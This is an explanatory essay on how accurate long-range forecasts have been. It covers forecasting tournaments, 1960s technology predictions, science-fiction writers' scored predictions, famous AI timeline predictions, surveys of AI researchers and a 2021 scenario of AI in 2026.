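Forecasting tournaments and websites provide many more forecasts, but few look more than a couple of years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best methods for combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure includes both forecasts made months ahead and forecasts made just before the answer was known.

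A chart that Open Philanthropy reproduced shows accuracy separately for ordinary participants and superforecasters, on a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but the chart can't show what happens after the first year.

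In data from two public websites, accuracy at first seems to depend little on how far ahead a forecast reaches. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions, and found that the forecasts reaching furthest ahead had the best scores.

| Time until the answer | PredictionBook forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
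| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for judging answers, users' combined forecasts scored 0.151 at horizons under a year and just under 0.17 at longer ones. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon in the forecasts its staff had made by March 2022.

Five-year forecasts can score as well as one-year forecasts even if five years is harder to forecast, because people choose which questions to ask and the long-range ones may be easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that easy questions score 0.05 a year ahead and 0.08 five years ahead, and hard questions score 0.20 and 0.23. Accuracy falls with distance on both kinds. But if 80% of the one-year questions are hard and only 20% of the five-year questions are, the averages are 0.17 at one year and 0.11 at five, so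 the five-year forecasts look more accurate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Rethink Priorities considers it a very plausible explanation for the PredictionBook scores. When people forecast the same PredictionBook question at different times, the earlier forecasts did tend to be worse.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes that problem but creates another. Suppose an earthquake has a 30% chance of striking a region within a year, spread evenly over the year, and nobody can predict when. At the start, the best forecast is 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. With one month left, either the earthquake has happened and everyone knows it, or the remaining chance is about 3%. The expected score is now 0.02, about ten times better, because most of the year has passed and not because the forecaster has learned anything about earthquakes. The same effect explains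 part of the improvement on any question that asks whether something will happen by a certain date.

In a fair test, forecasters would estimate the chances of many similar events at several distances into the future, with the same length of time for each event to happen. For example, they could estimate the chance of a border change in 2030 and in 2050. The 25-year study used the same countries at every horizon, which kept the mix of questions constant, but its periods all started in the same year, so they overlapped and the longer ones gave events more time to happen.

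On both platforms, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap grew as forecasts reached further ahead. This bias may be the platforms' main lesson for long-range forecasting. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data. For forecasts more than five years ahead, it lowers a stated 80% to about 58% and a stated 50% to about 32%. The corrected forecasts were still not well calibrated, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the bias. People may find it hard to give a plausible story a low probability when it has many years to come true.

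Nobody can use forecasting sites such as Metaculus to measure how accurate forecasts are 20 years ahead. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts made five years before the answer was known.

### From slow variables to new technology

Proliferation experts were predicting the spread of a weapon that had existed since 1945. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that most of the experts' forecasts could be reproduced from the answers to a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether other countries can reassure or pressure it into stopping. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in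 2006, nine years after the forecast.

Some questions about a new technology resemble asking in 1997 which countries would build nuclear weapons. Everyone knew by then that a bomb could be built and roughly how. Similarly, once one company or country has built a powerful AI system, a specialist can ask who else has the chips, the staff and a reason to catch up. The date of the first such system is harder to forecast because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

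Questions about how governments will respond to the technology are probably more like the border questions, on which specialists had no advantage and forecasts lost most of their skill after 25 years. A forecast that depends on a treaty holding for decades, or on two rival states continuing to race, should therefore be less certain than one that depends only on how long it takes to build a factory.

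Tetlock and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change becomes unstable, as in a sudden surge of border changes. The forecasters they studied did well partly because most things stayed the same. A transformative technology would presumably speed up many slow-changing variables at once, and a forecaster who had learned from stable decades to expect little change would then be wrong about most of them.

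## How did past technology forecasts of ten years or more turn out?

Tetlock could score his 25-year forecasts because he wrote the questions with scoring in mind. Few technology forecasters took the same care. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He found a handful of systematic studies and thought it was hard to learn much from any of them.

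### Why the record is hard to read

In 1972 forecasters expected carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 in 2000, so the forecast was about 3% too high. Muehlhauser contrasts forecasts this precise with a vaguer 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. People could disagree about whether it made the forecast right, depending on whether they think a high-IQ machine only needs to play chess well or must also hold a conversation.

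Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Forecasters in 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have over a million people by 2000. The actual number depends on how city boundaries are drawn, and neither of the two sources researchers found gave figures for 2000.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute because readers can misunderstand them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

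It is hard to tell a good forecast from an easy one without a baseline. The carbon dioxide forecast is unusual because it has an obvious one, a straight line extended from past measurements, which nobody can draw for high-IQ machines. The concentration had risen by about 9 parts per million in the ten years to 1972, and at that rate it would have reached about 353 in 2000. That is 17 too low, while the forecast was 10 too high, so the forecast was more accurate than simple extrapolation.

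Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran even the most famous forecasting exercises, or their funders, ever checked how the forecasts turned out. The forecasters therefore had little reason to be careful, and their record may understate how well careful forecasters could do.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight people with scientific and industrial experience rated each forecast from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to one that might still happen, and a 4 or 5 to a mistake.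 About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

Averaging the scores has odd effects. A forecast fails if six judges give it 2 and two give it 3, although three-quarters of the panel think it came true. It passes if four give it 1 and four give it 3, although half think it hasn't happened. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser accepts Albright's method as reasonable and doubts that combining the scores differently would change the overall picture much. The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were.

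Kahn and Wiener wrote that others could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation on their first list, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than that, they were very confident in it, but they may not have separated the two lists so neatly.

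Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even if we assume they gave each innovation only a 75% chance. If 45 of the 100 happened, their Brier score was 0.34 at 75% each and 0.47 at 92% each. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener did write that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of very likely innovations is hard to read as anything other than a set of predictions.

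### Larger studies

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues assessed a broader collection of forecasts, in work that grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. They determined the outcomes themselves and counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than about 30% of the forecast's horizon. For a forecast made in 1978 about 1990, that allowed an error of 3.6 years.

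The researchers used the success rate of random forecasts as a baseline, which Muehlhauser didn't find convincing. That rate depends heavily on what "random" means. Suppose someone forecasts an event in ten years, and any date from seven to thirteen years away counts as a success. The chance of success is 30% if the event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next twenty years, but only 15% if the period is forty years.

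Open Philanthropy then paid Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to do a follow-up study, published in 2018, of long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser chose source documents whose authors seemed to have made a serious effort. Mullins registered her plan in advance and assessed more than 400 forecasts with a similar scoring rule, treating each as a claim about when something would first happen.

Open Philanthropy describes some strange results in the study's scoring. Forecasters in 1975 correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study marked them wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had reached about 55% too early. Under the same rule, the carbon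 dioxide forecast would count as correct, because the concentration reached 380 parts per million about five years late and a 28-year horizon allows an error of more than eight years. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought others could usefully rescore its forecasts.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Karnofsky later gave overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two of the studies in Muehlhauser's review, and the 76% appears to be for Kott and Perconti's study. He cautioned that such rates mean little without a sense of how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser included Kott and Perconti's study among those that had many of the problems he had described.

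### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to examine the track record of people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of that writing and, with hired helpers, marked each prediction as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

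Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports the results for predictions of 30 years or more. His hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column shows the hit rates if all of these count as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
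| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's record looked much worse. Of his predictions that Arb rated difficult, 17 had clear results, and only one of those was correct.

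Arb again had no baseline, so it rated difficulty by guessing how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Across the three writers, 40% of the difficult predictions came true, compared with 44% of all predictions. The small gap could mean that the writers had real insight, or that people in 2022 were poor judges of what had seemed difficult decades earlier.

Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine". The writers had guessed casually, without weighing evidence or stating probabilities, and still got many non-obvious things right. He expected people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast to do better. He accepted that past forecasters were overconfident, but rejected the claim that they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

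Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict in September 2022. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. The predictions of several others, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score. Luu thought the futurists relied on one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, and understood their subjects only superficially.

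### Scoring one prediction both ways

Luu and Karnofsky mostly looked at different forecasters, so both could be right about the ones they chose. Luu also objected to how Arb and Karnofsky had scored the novelists. He thought near misses should count as wrong, and he would have refused to grade many predictions that Arb marked right, such as a prediction that something "may well" happen.

A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how graders divide and interpret predictions. For example, Clarke wrote in his 1986 book about life in 2019 that more and more descendants of factory robots would move into better jobs, including as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, companions and astronauts. Arb split this sentence into separate predictions and marked the explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and inspectors right and the companions wrong,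 for a score of four out of five. Its evidence for crime fighters included a robot that Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a suspect with explosives.

A strict scorer could treat the sentence as one prediction and mark it wrong because the companions hadn't arrived, giving it zero out of one instead of four out of five. Luu might well have left the sentence out, since he declined to score predictions that an existing trend would grow somewhat.

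Other vague predictions count as successes too. Arb marked Clarke right for writing that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, though it noted that this was "almost too vague to mean anything". But Arb's scoring decisions didn't always favor the forecasters. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote, without giving a date, that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away. Arb gave the prediction a date of 1997 and marked it wrong. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France.

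Together, small choices like these can change a forecaster's score substantially. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are precise and right, 40 are precise and wrong, 30 are vague but arguably right, and 10 are near misses. A generous scorer who counts the vague ones as right and leaves out the near misses gets 50 out of 90, or 56%. A strict scorer who leaves out the vague ones and counts the near misses as wrong gets 20 out of 70, or 29%.

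Scorers can disagree even when they use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (early 2025), Spicer had AI models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of these predictions matched ones that Arb had scored. The models gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb did, and were generally harsher.

Strict scoring alone doesn't explain the gap between the novelists and Luu's futurists. Luu wrote that the three novelists still scored much higher when near misses were counted as wrong. His objection is stronger against Karnofsky's use of the results. A hit rate from vague predictions can't be used to estimate how often precise ones will come true, and stating a probability helps only if the forecaster knows enough to choose a good one.

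### What went with better forecasts

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend a great deal on its subject. According to Albright, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, but no more than half did in any of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain the difference from their data. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts of military information technology were much more accurate than forecasts of weapons and other physical systems.

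Albright suggests that falling costs made computing more predictable, because cheaper tools let more people innovate, which kept the trend going. But lists like Kahn and Wiener's consist mostly of predictions that new things will appear, so they will score best in the fields where the most new things appeared. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. An optimist could therefore have done best on computers without understanding them any better than aircraft or drugs. The three studies also cover much the same decades, so they partly describe the same computer boom.

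Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when their horizons were shorter. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the same advantage for trend methods in an earlier report from the project.

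The evidence that longer-range forecasts did worse is fairly convincing, because the scoring rule allows them larger errors. The evidence on forecasting methods is weaker, because nobody assigned the methods at random. Forecasters can use trends only where they have data, and forecasting may be easier in those areas.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. This contradicts the common impression, repeated in the informal LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists expect events too early. The discrepancy may arise because researchers can measure a timing error exactly only after the event has happened. For example, undersea colonies still don't exist, so forecasts that they would exist by 2000 have no final error to include in an average.

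Experts' forecasts have a mixed record. Luu contrasted his futurists with people who knew their subjects well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. That shows good judgement, but it doesn't tell us what new technology is coming. In 1976 the historian George Wise compared American technology predictions from 1890 to 1940 with what had happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and technical experts were at best slightly more accurate than other people.

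Wise also found that people predicted new technologies better than they predicted the effects of those technologies. Arb's scores for the three novelists show the same pattern when Karnofsky's totals are split into predictions about what technology could do and predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

| Author | What technology could do | Economic and cultural predictions |
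|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the scoring was subjective, but the difference is in the same direction for all three writers and for Wise's much older predictions. A plausible reason is that a prediction about a machine's abilities comes true if the machine works, while a prediction about its effects also depends on whether people want it. Kay's example is the automated grocery store, which was technically feasible by 1998 but unwanted by shoppers.

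## How did long-range predictions of AI turn out?

People have predicted human-level AI since the first computers, and many of their dates have passed. AI can do some things that few people expected so soon, such as solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level, but it still can't do every job that people do. Some old forecasts are easy to judge, while others, including several of the most famous, are still open.

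### What the best-known forecasters wrote

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reprints the proposal's opening paragraph. The organisers wanted ten men to spend two months working on machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. The latest forecast in the table below is from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who published it on his blog at the end of 2011.

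| Forecast | Wording | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in a summer | Far too optimistic |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | Failed, though he allowed until 2030 |
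| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match the brain "will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s" | Right, if his estimate of the brain is |
| Kurzweil, from 1999 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity comes in 2045 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI: "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Open |

The Dartmouth organisers promised only an advance on some of their four tasks, which is less than people remember. Armstrong and colleagues still judge them badly wrong, because every task proved much harder than the organisers expected. About seventy years later, machines can do all four to some degree. The organisers were also wrong about the method. They conjectured that people could describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but today's models learned language from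 examples rather than from such a description.

The date Good predicted for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one. His claim that such a machine would start an intelligence explosion cannot be tested until one exists. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people across the board. He had also written that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that wider range has not yet passed.

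Moravec's forecast was right about computer hardware, which he could extrapolate. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 100 trillion instructions a second, and by 2025 a graphics card costing around $2,000 could do roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. But he also expected AI performance to keep pace with the hardware available to researchers, and a home computer with such a card is not as intelligent as a person.

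Whether a machine passes the Turing test, in which it tries to pass for a person in conversation, depends heavily on the rules. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool at least 30% of ordinary questioners for five minutes. In a 2025 experiment, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. By Turing's own standard, his prediction came true, but about 25 years later than he expected. Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass by 2029 is still open, and it has much stricter rules, with hours of questioning.

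Legg's forecast can't be proven wrong yet, because he gave a spread of dates and much of it lies ahead. He also made a forecast that can be checked, predicting an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human abilities.) By proto-AGI he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, most of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption pictures and control a robot arm, appeared in 2022, so Legg's date was a few years too early even if we generously count Gato as a proto-AGI.

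### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

These forecasters are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

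The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after leaving out the seven beyond 2100. Whatever the true date is, the typical error (the root-mean-square error) of these forecasts must be at least 26 years, because it can't be smaller than their standard deviation.

Over a third of the forecasters expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they wrote. One popular explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make the work seem important but too late for anyone to refute during the forecaster's current career. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this idea, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the forecaster's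 expected death.

The most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Thirty-four per cent of the supposed experts and 39% of the supposed non-experts chose dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

The error in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) came from a misread column. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, but none for whether they were an expert. Sixty-two predictions had the entry "expert authority" in that column, exactly the number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong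 and Sotala agreed that this was the mistake.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters did.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although the data are very sparse. People who worked on general AI were the most optimistic, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this kind of selection makes the median predicted date about two decades too early.

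The corrected figures still show wide disagreement, and they still show the cluster except among the "others". The claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict no longer holds. But the corrected figures don't show that experts are more accurate, since two groups can give different dates and both be wrong.

### Why a date is a bad question for experts

Armstrong and colleagues had a separate argument against trusting experts on dates, which the error does not affect. Psychologists who study expertise find that how well experts perform depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they quickly learn whether they were right, and when they can divide the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. Someone who predicts when AI will arrive has almost none of these advantages. The only clearly favourable condition Armstrong and colleagues found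 was that everyone expects some errors.

They also distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least on other people's projects. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have rarely tried to predict when somebody will prove it. If AI needs ideas of that kind, forecasts of its arrival should have very wide error bars.

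On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. In September an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both problems carried a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes Navier–Stokes as only the second of the seven prize problems to be solved.

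This weakens the distinction between grind and insight. AI companies spent years adding computing power and improving their training methods, and the resulting models helped supply ideas that mathematicians had lacked for generations. If enough grind can produce insight, forecasters should be able to learn more from trends in computing than Armstrong and colleagues thought. But some of those training methods were new ideas, and few people in 2014 could have said which trend to follow.

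It is also hard to choose which expert to believe. The Dartmouth organisers had built or designed some of the earliest computing machines, and their plan was careful and well divided into parts. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI when he attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). Anyone who judged by credentials would have backed the computer scientists, but Dreyfus was right that their optimism would fade and that ambiguity and context in language were major obstacles.

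Dreyfus went too far, though. He thought digital computers might be close to their limit and that builders of intelligent machines would eventually need something non-digital. Language models running on digital chips now handle the ambiguity he thought digital computers could not handle. His main conclusion looks wrong today, although he looked like one of the best forecasters in the field in 1990.

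Armstrong and colleagues extracted a forecast from the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. They reasoned that if Searle's intuition is right, a team that builds AI from brain-like components should have a better chance than one that writes ordinary software. In 2014, they thought it was too early to judge this forecast. Neural networks are loosely based on the brain, but they are still programs on ordinary chips, so the forecast has done badly so far. Searle never made this forecast, and his argument about understanding doesn't depend on it.

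### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes his forecasts unusually easy to test. Armstrong and colleagues divided the 2009 list into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers to assess in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

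Armstrong and colleagues found the total of 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Kurzweil cited assessments that gave him much higher scores, 102 out of 108 and later 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of computing deserved more trust than his judgement, since he didn't seem to learn from his mistakes.

In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. They rated more than half of the statements false and about a quarter true or weakly true. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that people would routinely communicate through displays in glasses and contact lenses. He wrote both lists at the same time, so the fall from 42% on the earlier list is some of the more direct evidence that forecasts are less accurate at twenty years than at ten. However, nobody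 checked whether the two lists were equally difficult.

Kurzweil explains his forecasts with a "law of accelerating returns", which covers the evolution of life as well as technology. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A large meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, so the law can't really fix the pace of events. They make the same objection to Hanson's growth modes, because the industrial revolution could plausibly have started much earlier or later. The steady improvement of computers passes the test more easily, because it is hard to imagine the past fifty years of technological civilisation without it. Kurzweil's successful forecasts came mostly from that trend.

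### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid a bias in published dates, which come only from people with something striking to say. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare three later rounds. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked other respondents when machines could do the same for every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

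| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers predicted for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months around the launch of ChatGPT, although the definition had not changed. Researchers may have learned a great deal in those months, but if so, their earlier answers should have been much less certain.

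The wording of the questions made a bigger difference than the shift between the rounds. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years implied an even chance within 17 years, while those given fixed years and asked for the probabilities implied 34. The gap between tasks and occupations, which troubled Hanson, was about 70 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. Respondents asked about occupations had to start by thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious.

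Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. As Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, researchers have to use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's few answers and to combine the curves.

Respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028, and it can do that now. They thought all but six of the tasks would probably be feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list, which AI did in less than three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the experts on another panel gave AI only a 30% chance of doing this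 by 2040.

The 2023 round seems to be the latest Grace's team has published. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she wrote that results from 2024 "should be out soon".

### A scenario for 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, tried a very different method. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly. Five years is a short horizon for this subject, but few people have tested detailed causal forecasting of AI over even that long.

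*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo made these forecasts alone, mostly from intuition and in about an hour, but some were remarkably accurate for predictions written before ChatGPT. He expected companies to earn enough from chatbots in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so. He also estimated the computation in the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. His entry for 2025 reads "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and describes developers making models work longer before they answer, as reasoning models do. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

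Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes with the journalist Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. His largest error was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate territories by 2026, each with its own software. He is unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run it don't publish their results.

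The claims about technology were more accurate than those about society, as with the science-fiction writers. Kokotajlo also underestimated some abilities. In his story, the AIs of 2025 produce mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage" when people ask them for research ideas, and his account of 2026 includes nothing like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The scenario is good evidence that causal reasoning can work over a few years, but it doesn't test causal reasoning alone. Kokotajlo took the falling cost of training from Cotra's forecast and added his own adjustments, so much of the timing came from extrapolated trends. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He used causal reasoning mainly to work out the order of events. Once a model can predict text, the next step is to make it a chatbot, then to let it write notes to itself, then to combine several models into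 an agent.

Selection is also a problem. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for a workshop on such stories, and people reread this one because it did well. The warmest review is by Scott Alexander, who had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions.

### Naming the right decade

A forecaster can be wrong about when a machine will do something or about what its success will mean, and early predictions about computer chess were wrong about both. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1958 they and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They would have been wrong about this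 even if they had got the date right, because Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, won by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Errors about when something will happen can waste less preparation than errors about what will happen. Someone who prepared in 1990 for machines that converse, but expected them twenty years too early, could still have used most of that work later. Someone who read Kokotajlo in 2021 and prepared for a divided internet would have prepared for the wrong problem, even with the timing right.

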